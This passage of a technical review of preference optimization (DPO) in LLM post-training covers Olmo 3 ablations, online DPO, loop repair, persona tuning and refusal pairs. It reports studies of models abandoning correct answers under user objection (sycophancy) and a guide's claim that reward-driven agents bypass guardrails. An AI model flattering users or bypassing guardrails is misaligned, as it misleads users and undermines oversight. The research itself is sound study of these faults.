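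Geng and colleagues studied training on responses from models weaker than the student, but here Qwen3 32B outscores the Olmo student by 13 points. Surprisingly, training the student to imitate this better model still hurt its performance. The Olmo team conjectures that the original SFT data was even stronger, so these answers had nothing to add as examples. The change of prompts may also have contributed, since mathematics made up about 38% of the SFT examples but only 10% of the DPO prompts. That could help explain why continued SFT failed, but not why DPO succeeded on the same prompts.

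### SFT or DPO as the starting point for RLVR

To test whether RLVR could reach the same performance without DPO, the team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter model twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
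| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Using all three stages gave the best average, 2.2 points above SFT and RLVR without DPO. RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so *Olmo 3*'s conclusion that RLVR yields greater improvements after DPO is true of the final score but not of the gain. DPO had raised the average by 2.6 points before RLVR, and most of that lead remained afterward. These averages don't suggest that DPO made the reinforcement learning itself more effective.

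Each result in the table comes from a single run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. GPQA has the largest difference (7.5 points) but is also the noisiest benchmark, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of one model. The advantage across the other nine benchmarks is still 1.6 points. The SFT start finished slightly ahead on ZebraLogic and IFEval, but those margins are probably noise.

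The two runs used somewhat different data because the team had removed prompts that each run's starting model already solved easily. The team ruled out this difference as a confounder by showing that the SFT start performed about as well on the prompts selected for the DPO model.

Scores during training show the differences between benchmarks more clearly than the final averages do. On Omega, a mathematics benchmark whose training problems were part of the RLVR data, the runs that started from the SFT and DPO models finished with about the same score. On AIME 2025, the SFT run began lower and nearly caught up. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark where RLVR did not improve scores, the DPO run kept its lead.

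### How much each stage added at 32 billion parameters

The team first released the larger model as Olmo 3 Think, after 750 steps of RLVR. They then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps (3.0) | RLVR, 2,300 steps (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
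| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Omega | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| BigBenchHard | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| AGI Eval | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| MBPP+ | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Mean of these ten | 75.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.9 |

On this measure, DPO added 2.4 points, the first 750 steps of RLVR added 1.3, and the remaining 1,550 steps added another 1.6. SFT added far more than either DPO or RLVR because it taught the model to write long traces. The DPO gain is concentrated in LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 and ZebraLogic, and on code, DPO added more than all the RLVR that followed.

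On IFBench, which tests instruction following with unfamiliar kinds of constraints, the score instead fell from 37.0 to 34.4 with DPO, then rose to 47.6 and finally 68.1 with RLVR. Programs can check such constraints directly, and the RLVR prompts contained similar ones, though not those in the test. Including such benchmarks in the average would make DPO look much less important.

DPO has the advantage of needing less compute. A full sweep of learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run, so one run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The extension to Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the preference pairs and the days lost to an unstable cluster.

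### New ability or better odds

The claim that DPO adds ability rests partly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Training can raise pass@1 just by making a model more consistent on problems it already solves sometimes. On both AIME contests, the DPO model had higher pass@k than the SFT model for every k up to 32, even though its outputs had lower entropy (its probability was concentrated on fewer options). The team concluded that DPO had expanded the model's "reasoning frontier".

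That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Suppose the SFT model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@32 is then $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or 48%. If DPO doubles the success rate to 4%, pass@32 rises to 73%, even though the SFT model could already solve the problem. Distinguishing a new ability from a rare one that became more frequent would take far larger values of k, and each contest has only 30 problems. The result is consistent with offline pairs working best on behaviour the model can already produce.

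The distinction may not matter much for RLVR. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so raising a success rate from 2% to 4% gives it more groups to learn from. This is a plausible reason to run DPO first, although RLVR produced no larger gain after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter comparison.

### What the pairs teach

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the first Olmo ablation. It started from Nemotron-8B, an NVIDIA reasoning model, and compared two sets of mathematics pairs. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers, and a checker confirmed that the chosen one was right and the rejected one wrong. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, with no checking. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the score, while DPO gave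 similar gains with either set. When stronger models wrote the chosen answers, mathematics scores barely changed, but scores in science and code, which were not in the training data, kept rising.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether preference pairs help by teaching correctness. They took answers to 3,500 problems from a single model and built four sets of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four sets, even wrong over right, raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Right over wrong raised it most.

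Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. In support, 5,000 pairs selected by how well each step follows from the last did at least as well as the full 16,500. The four-way experiment could also mean that some of the improvement comes from DPO training in general, rather than from a difference in quality between the paired answers. If only correctness decided the order within a pair, two right answers from the same model would have no consistent gap between them, so a gain from such pairs would suggest this explanation. Geng and colleagues found otherwise in their own control. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller sibling raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while the reverse order lowered it to 63.2.

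A more serious challenge concerns the use of only two models to write all the pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit that differs between the two models predicts the label. If the chosen model has a habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, then a classifier that sees only this habit picks out the chosen answer with accuracy

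$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone are enough to identify the chosen answer 70% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because the same habit recurs in them. When many models supply both the chosen and the rejected answers, such habits partly cancel out.

Curci and colleagues took the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, kept the prompts and regenerated the answers with one pair of models at a time, including Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the pair used for Olmo 3. The original data, built with many models and a judge, raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other small models showed the same pattern with answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. However, Geng and colleagues had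 found that data from a single pair matched the original preference data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Different model sizes, prompts and benchmarks could explain the disagreement. Neither group tested a recipe with long reasoning traces followed by RLVR.

Olmo 3 Think improved despite using exactly this arrangement, possibly because one of the surface habits happened to help. *Olmo 3* notes that larger models tend to write longer answers and that longer output helps in reasoning tasks. The team limited the length gap within each pair in the chat data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, but the filtering steps for the Think pairs include no such limit. If the 32B traces were also longer, some of the DPO gain may come from teaching the model to reason for longer. That would still be a capability gain, but other methods could produce it more easily.

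*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues against using DPO for reasoning. An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so training should make right answers more probable, which the DPO loss does not guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the implicit reward of the chosen answers stopped growing late in training, while that of the rejected answers fell sharply. This is a good argument against ending a reasoning recipe with DPO, but it is weaker when RLVR comes next, because RLVR directly reinforces the right answers that the model samples.

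### Whether longer RLVR or distillation makes the stage redundant

The evidence on longer RLVR is incomplete. At 7 billion parameters, the run that started from SFT nearly caught up with the DPO start on the mathematics that RLVR targeted, which suggests that DPO shortens training there more than it improves the final result. The 32-billion-parameter run was still improving when the team stopped it at 2,300 steps for lack of compute, but it began from the DPO checkpoint, so it doesn't show how well an SFT start would have done. A matched pair of runs at this length would settle the question, but each would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours. For a developer with only enough compute for a few hundred steps, DPO looks worthwhile even if its advantage would disappear with longer training.

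On-policy distillation is a more direct competitor, because it too prepares a model for RLVR. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared it with SFT as a starting point. RLVR from the SFT checkpoints stalled by step 100, while RLVR from the distilled checkpoints was still improving at step 260. More varied outputs don't fully explain the difference, since SFT checkpoints with similar or higher entropy still finished lower. The starting point mattered more here than in the Olmo ablation, where both starts gained about equally from RLVR. The experiment didn't compare distillation with DPO, so it doesn't rank the two, but it makes it less likely that DPO is the only useful step between imitation and reinforcement learning. DPO still has a practical advantage because it needs only finished text from two other models, whereas on-policy distillation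 needs a teacher that can score every token the student generates.

Some 2026 developers skip preference tuning before reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with an instruct and a thinking version, both of which went straight from SFT to RLVR. Its developers chose RLVR over human-feedback training because a program could check responses to every prompt in their data. They report no comparison with a DPO stage, so their choice is little evidence of what DPO would have added.

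Some smaller projects still use the three-stage order. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then DPO, then GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. The paper keeps DPO fixed while testing a different part of the pipeline, so it is better evidence that DPO is still customary than that it improves results.

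*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the same order for an agent that acts on websites, but for a different reason from the Olmo team's. It says DPO should establish taste and safety before reinforcement learning begins, because a model rewarded only for finishing tasks will become less polite or bypass a guardrail to finish a few more. These preferences may not last, however. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6. The score fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of RLVR and to 69.1 after 2,300, even though the RLVR data included chat answers.

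## Tuning chat quality, style and length

DPO improved Olmo 3 Think's chat performance, but the model lost those gains during the reinforcement learning that followed. A developer can avoid that by running DPO last, as Mistral AI did for the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, its December 2025 family of open-weight models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Other developers kept DPO earlier and controlled answer length through their choice of preference pairs, or used narrow preference data to remove one fault or give a model a character. Chat tuning can also have side effects that chat scores don't measure, such as making a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

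### Online DPO after reinforcement learning

Each Ministral 3 reasoning model went through SFT on a mix of short and long reasoning, then GRPO, then online DPO. GRPO began with mathematics, code and visual reasoning. It then moved to chat and instruction following, where a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria and the reward was the share of criteria met. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning models still lagged in ordinary conversation, and Mistral added online DPO to fix this.

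For each prompt, the procedure works as follows:

1. The current model writes two answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's raw probabilities do. It can call tools while it writes.
2. Mistral's software strips the reasoning trace from both answers.
3. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and the two answers, and estimates the probability that each is the preferred one.
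4. An answer that has fallen into an endless loop automatically counts as the loser.
5. The model takes a training step on a DPO loss that uses the estimated probabilities instead of a fixed winner and loser.

Researchers call such probabilities soft labels. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the first answer is better, and $m$ is its implicit reward minus that of the second, the standard form of such a loss is

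$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Ordinary DPO is the case $p = 1$, in which a larger margin $m$ always lowers the loss. With soft labels, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. For $p = 0.7$, this happens at a margin of 0.85, and if the margin is larger, the update reduces it. Near-ties therefore change the model very little, which matters when both answers come from the same model and often differ only slightly.

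The drawback is that the loss now depends on how well calibrated the reward model's probabilities are. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to comparisons that it gets right only 70% of the time, the target margin rises from 0.85 to 2.9. Mistral adjusted the reward model's temperature to calibrate these probabilities and rescaled the loss so that the result depended less on β.

Removing the reasoning trace before scoring makes sense because users mostly judge the final answer. It also keeps the reward model from scoring an answer higher because of how its reasoning looks. The rule about loops depends on fresh samples, since a stored dataset is unlikely to contain the loops that the current model falls into. Mistral found that online DPO aligned the models with human preferences much better than SFT or offline DPO, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

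The final DPO stage substantially improved the 14B and 8B reasoning models on every chat benchmark that Mistral tested. The 3B model showed no significant improvement on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO version because it did better in internal human evaluations. The 3B base model was also more sensitive to training settings than the larger ones. Mistral's before-and-after comparison covers only chat, so it doesn't show whether DPO reduced mathematical accuracy. The released 14B model scored 85.0% on AIME 2025, so any loss can't have been severe. But that score counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, so single-attempt accuracy could still have fallen moderately.

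Preference tuning also affected these models through their teachers. Mistral compared two versions of its larger Mistral Medium 3 as SFT teachers, one trained only with SFT and one also tuned on preferences. The preference-tuned teacher always produced a substantially better student, and the advantage persisted after the student's own preference tuning. A model trained without DPO may therefore still pick up some of DPO's effects from its teacher.

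Meta had already moved DPO to the end of post-training in Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of Meta's disclosures, lists the stages as light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Llama 3 had used no online reinforcement learning. In its April 2025 announcement, excerpted in a page of notes titled *llama 4*, Meta explained that SFT and DPO can over-constrain a model.

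This reason for the new order is plausible, because if DPO narrows the range of answers a model gives, reinforcement learning has fewer good ones to find and reinforce. But in Olmo 3 Think, DPO lowered entropy and still produced a better starting point for RLVR. Whether early DPO hinders reinforcement learning probably depends on the preference pairs, and Meta did not publish its pairs or measure the DPO stage separately.

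### Building chat pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct

The Allen Institute kept DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace. About half of its roughly 260,000 pairs came from delta learning, again with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of strong and weak models, and the worst answer became the rejected one.

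The table shows how each change affected a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The average covers nine benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval | MATH | IFEval | BigBenchHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 47.5 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
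| + weak models in the pool | 56.3 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| + worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Delta learning + judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

*Olmo 3* describes the weaker rejected answers as critical, and they added 2 points to the average but did not improve the AlpacaEval score. That chat score had already risen from 35.2 to 47.5 when the team used better models and a better judge, and it was 47.0 after both changes to the rejected answers. Contrast between chosen and rejected answers seems to have mattered more for other skills than for chat. Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best result, although BigBenchHard alone accounts for about 70% of the gain over delta learning.

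Most preference datasets contain only single exchanges, so the team also built 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. For half of them, a language model invented follow-up requests to an existing prompt. For the other half, the earlier turns were related questions or paraphrases of the prompt. The two conversations in a pair differed only in the last answer, because otherwise one conversation could be better in an early turn and worse in a later one. A strong and a weak model wrote the final answers, either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the same two Qwen models.

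### Shorter answers and later reinforcement learning

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and large models tend to write them. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. The team therefore limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. It tried several cutoffs, kept the best checkpoint for each, and chose among them by reading outputs and comparing scores with answer length.

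The cap made answers much shorter and lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH, where longer working helps. In the team's informal reading tests, people almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. The team accepted the lower scores for usability, but after reinforcement learning the length-controlled model was stronger. Its scores also rose more steadily, while runs from a higher-scoring checkpoint without the cap tended to become unstable or decline earlier.

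The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning of the 7-billion-parameter model cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, so a model that uses fewer tokens for the same work has more room to improve. If this conjecture is right, the benefit should be smaller where the limit is generous. Even so, the finding is a reason not to choose a DPO checkpoint only by its benchmark average if more training will follow.

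AlpacaEval measures chat quality on 805 prompts. A GPT-4 judge estimates how often the tested model's answers beat reference answers from GPT-4. The length-controlled version, which Olmo 3 uses, adjusts this win rate to reduce the judge's bias towards long answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) gives the details.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
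|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| 32B, ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| 32B, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 9.9. The smaller model kept nearly all of its gain. Reinforcement learning included chat prompts for both models, but this did not fully protect the chat score. The decline resembles the one in Olmo 3 Think and supports Mistral's decision to tune conversation last. However, this DPO stage also improved reasoning, adding 12 points on MATH and 20 on ZebraLogic. Running it last might have given up some of the benefit of starting reinforcement learning from a better model, but the team did not test that order.

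### Repairing a single fault

Some faults begin at an identifiable token, such as the first token of an overused phrase. In creative writing, for example, Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Pairs of complete stories are poorly suited to correcting this, because the two stories also differ in many other ways. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts the text just before the unwanted phrase and compares only possible next tokens. The rejected token is the one that starts the phrase, and the chosen tokens are plausible alternatives.

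Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the same data with DPO and with a new loss, final token preference optimization (FTPO), named for the last token of the text. DPO removed 80–82% of the unwanted patterns, but writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100, with repetition, spelling errors and a smaller vocabulary. FTPO removed 83–92% and kept quality within about 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO has only β to limit its side effects, which was 0.1 in the main comparison, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

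Jais 3, a family of six Arabic-centric models released in November 2026, was trained with FTPO to reduce repetition loops. Reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage until they run out of tokens and never reach an answer. Each repetition makes the next more probable, and a single loop can stall an agent in the middle of a task. SFT raised the loop rate in all six models, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%, so the developers ran a short FTPO stage between SFT and RLVR.

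*Jais 3* (2026) describes building each model's training data from its own outputs. The SFT model answered prompts at low temperatures, where loops are most common, and a program searched the answers for any passage that occurred at least four times in a row. The token that began the first repetition was the rejected token. The chosen tokens were up to 20 alternatives to which the model had assigned a reasonably high probability at that point. About 11,000 examples per model remained after filtering.

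The FTPO loss works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. If $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the logits of a chosen token and the rejected one, their gap is $\delta_c = z_c - z_r$. The preference part of the loss, averaged over the set $C$ of chosen tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon - \delta_c}\right), \qquad w_c = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \delta_c}{\varepsilon},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

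where clip keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 2$. The logarithm has the same shape as the DPO loss, since $-\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. But DPO never stops asking for a larger margin, whereas here the weight reaches zero once the gap is 2, which makes the chosen token about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. At a gap of 0 the weight is 1, and at a gap of 1 it is 0.5. The gap is also an absolute one, while DPO measures change from the reference model.

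The reference model instead appears in a penalty on changes to the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tether}} = \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{v \in N}\left(z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda_t}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T}\max\left(|z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected and chosen tokens, and $N$ the rest of the vocabulary. With $\lambda = 0.4$, $\lambda_t = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the logits of tokens in $T$ can move by 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that they face a much weaker penalty than those in $N$. All other logits should stay where they were. Paech and colleagues penalized changes in logits instead of using a KL penalty because probabilities must sum to one, so a large shift between two tokens changes the probabilities of others. A KL penalty would then push on logits unrelated to the fault.

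Training stopped when, on average, 35% of the chosen tokens in an example had become more probable than the rejected token. The developers then tested each model on 3,061 new prompts at three low temperatures. The table gives the share of answers that contained a loop.

| Model | Before SFT | SFT | FTPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
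| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This is a large effect for so little training, and FTPO also raised the 7B model's average Arabic score by about two points. Looping rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the recommended temperatures are higher than those in the test. RLVR reduced looping further, and it might have removed some of it without FTPO, because its instruction-following reward penalized repetition. Still, an answer stuck in a loop earns no reward on a math problem, so removing most loops first leaves more useful samples for reinforcement learning.

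### Giving a model a character

Developers also use preference pairs to change a model's manner throughout a conversation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. For each persona they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease the user gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with the constitution in its instructions, and the model being trained wrote the rejected answers without it.

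These rejected answers show exactly the default manner that training should replace, which offline pairs from other models often fail to do. The weakness is that every chosen answer comes from GLM 4.5 Air, so the chosen and rejected answers also differ in that model's other habits, which DPO may pass on along with the persona. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1, a small likelihood term on the chosen answers and an extra KL penalty for stability.

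After DPO, Maiya and colleagues had the model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then ran SFT on this text. To compare the two stages, they had the original model answer a question in its usual voice, asked the model from each stage to continue, and used a classifier to identify the persona in the continuation. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.79 after DPO to 0.95 after SFT for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B.

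A language model also judged the final versions more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75–88% of comparisons. DPO evidently taught the models the persona, but they were still easily made to drop it. The SFT stage also added more training and new data, so a longer DPO stage might have closed some of the gap.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced general ability, but their results are more mixed. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. Its score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, rose by about 10 points with each. These scores are for models that had been through both stages, so they don't show how much DPO contributed.

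DPO on style can also fail when a model reasons before it answers. The chosen and rejected outputs contain different reasoning, and the model may learn to tell the traces apart without changing how the answer sounds. Zhu (2026) avoided this in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* by copying the chosen answer's reasoning into the rejected output. The shared reasoning cancels in the gradient, so only the answer contributes to the update.

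Zhu used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. DPO raised the style score from 0.656 to 0.730, while similarity in meaning to the original sentence fell from 0.897 to 0.878. A language-model judge rated the DPO model 3.1 out of 5 for being in character, compared with 2.8 for the SFT version and 3.8 for a simpler SFT baseline. The style score and the judge clearly measure different things, so the higher style score is at best modest evidence that DPO improved the model's imitation of the characters.

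### Sycophantic agreement after DPO

A model that people enjoy talking to may also agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced this fault through the training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. It used 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gave a different answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

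The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and stayed at about that level through RLVR. Blank and colleagues then trained the SFT model on each source of pairs separately. The delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, higher than the full mix did. The GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the full mix's increase.

The pairs do not appear to favor sycophantic answers. Only 4% have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, none of which contains a sycophantic reply. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was usually the rejected one.

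Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give an answer. For sycophantic answers, that is roughly

$$\log\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

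where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the two models' sycophancy rates. This ratio accounted for 76% of the variation among 15 students trained on different pairs of models. Swapping the labels, so that the 0.6B model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered the student's rate to 0.6%.

The swap is strong evidence that the direction of the contrast matters, but weaker evidence that sycophancy itself passes from teacher to student. Larger models in the study were generally both more capable and more sycophantic, so a gap in some other trait could predict much the same result. That trait could be obedience, since several of the objections include a direct order for the model to correct itself.

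Six related preference losses, including two forms of APO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, whereas SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Filtering the data helped little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, and about 75,000 delta-learning pairs were enough to reach the full DPO model's sycophancy rate. Changing the source of the answers worked better. DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which a GPT judge had selected from many models' answers, slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the answers with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled from its level after SFT.

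That leaves developers with a trade-off. In the Olmo ablations, judged pairs and delta-learning pairs together averaged 60.4, compared with 57.4 for judged pairs alone and 57.6 for delta-learning pairs alone. Delta learning contributed most of the gain in mathematics. Rather than drop delta learning, a developer could look for a strong and a weak model with similar sycophancy rates, as Blank and colleagues suggest. Their results cover student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual quiz, and larger models may behave differently.

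### Harder to steer towards other views

Preference tuning gives a model a default way to answer, which users should still be able to override. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether users can do so. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, SFT on three models and reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama 3.1. At each checkpoint, they asked the questions neutrally and then with an instruction to take one side or the other.

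The trained side soon dominated the neutral answers, as intended. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to take the opposite side, even on topics absent from the training data. Weaker regularization towards the starting model made this worse for both DPO and reinforcement learning. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, they still stopped following these instructions, but later in training.

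Few of the steering failures came from refusal to obey. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which option matched the view it had been told to take. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that SFT had made almost impossible to steer and trained them briefly to recognize the matching option. Steerability on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition questions closely resembled the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar prompts.

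This experiment is more extreme than ordinary chat tuning because every preference favoured the same side of a single value, but persona training comes close. Maiya and colleagues counted a trained model as successful if it kept its persona after being told to drop the role-play. A user who wanted a plain answer from a sarcastic assistant would consider the same behaviour a failure to follow instructions. A developer who tunes a character with DPO should therefore check that it survives attempts to break it and that users can still turn it off when they have a good reason.

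## Training models to refuse harmful requests

A model needs to keep refusing dangerous requests even when a user argues with it. Developers often teach refusals with preference pairs. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Falcon 11B with preference losses raised its safety score from 57.6% to 99.9% but made it worse at mathematics. If the refusal pairs are poorly chosen, though, DPO can make a model refuse less often than before.

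### Two kinds of safety pair

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is on holiday. The chosen answer declines and suggests phoning the neighbour or the building manager if something is wrong. The rejected answer explains how to force the lock. A second user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The chosen answer explains how to end the process, and the rejected answer declines because it mistakes the request for one about killing.

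If the training data contains only harmful prompts with the refusal preferred, a model can lower the loss by refusing everything. Adding harmless prompts with the answer preferred makes that strategy less effective. When 90% of the pairs have the refusal preferred, always choosing the refusal orders 90% of them correctly. At 50%, it does no better than chance, and the model has to use the prompt. The harmless prompts are most useful when they resemble harmful ones, since a question about soup teaches the model little about which requests to refuse.

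Developers get the chosen and rejected answers in different ways. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several answers from the model it is about to train, then scores each for helpfulness with one model and for harm with another. It takes the chosen answer from those rated safe, or nearly safe if none qualifies. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses a safer model's answer as the chosen one and the original model's answer as the rejected one. In its tests, DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse, while SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. SFT followed by DPO produced answers that were both fluent and safe.

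### Safety data and scores in Olmo 3

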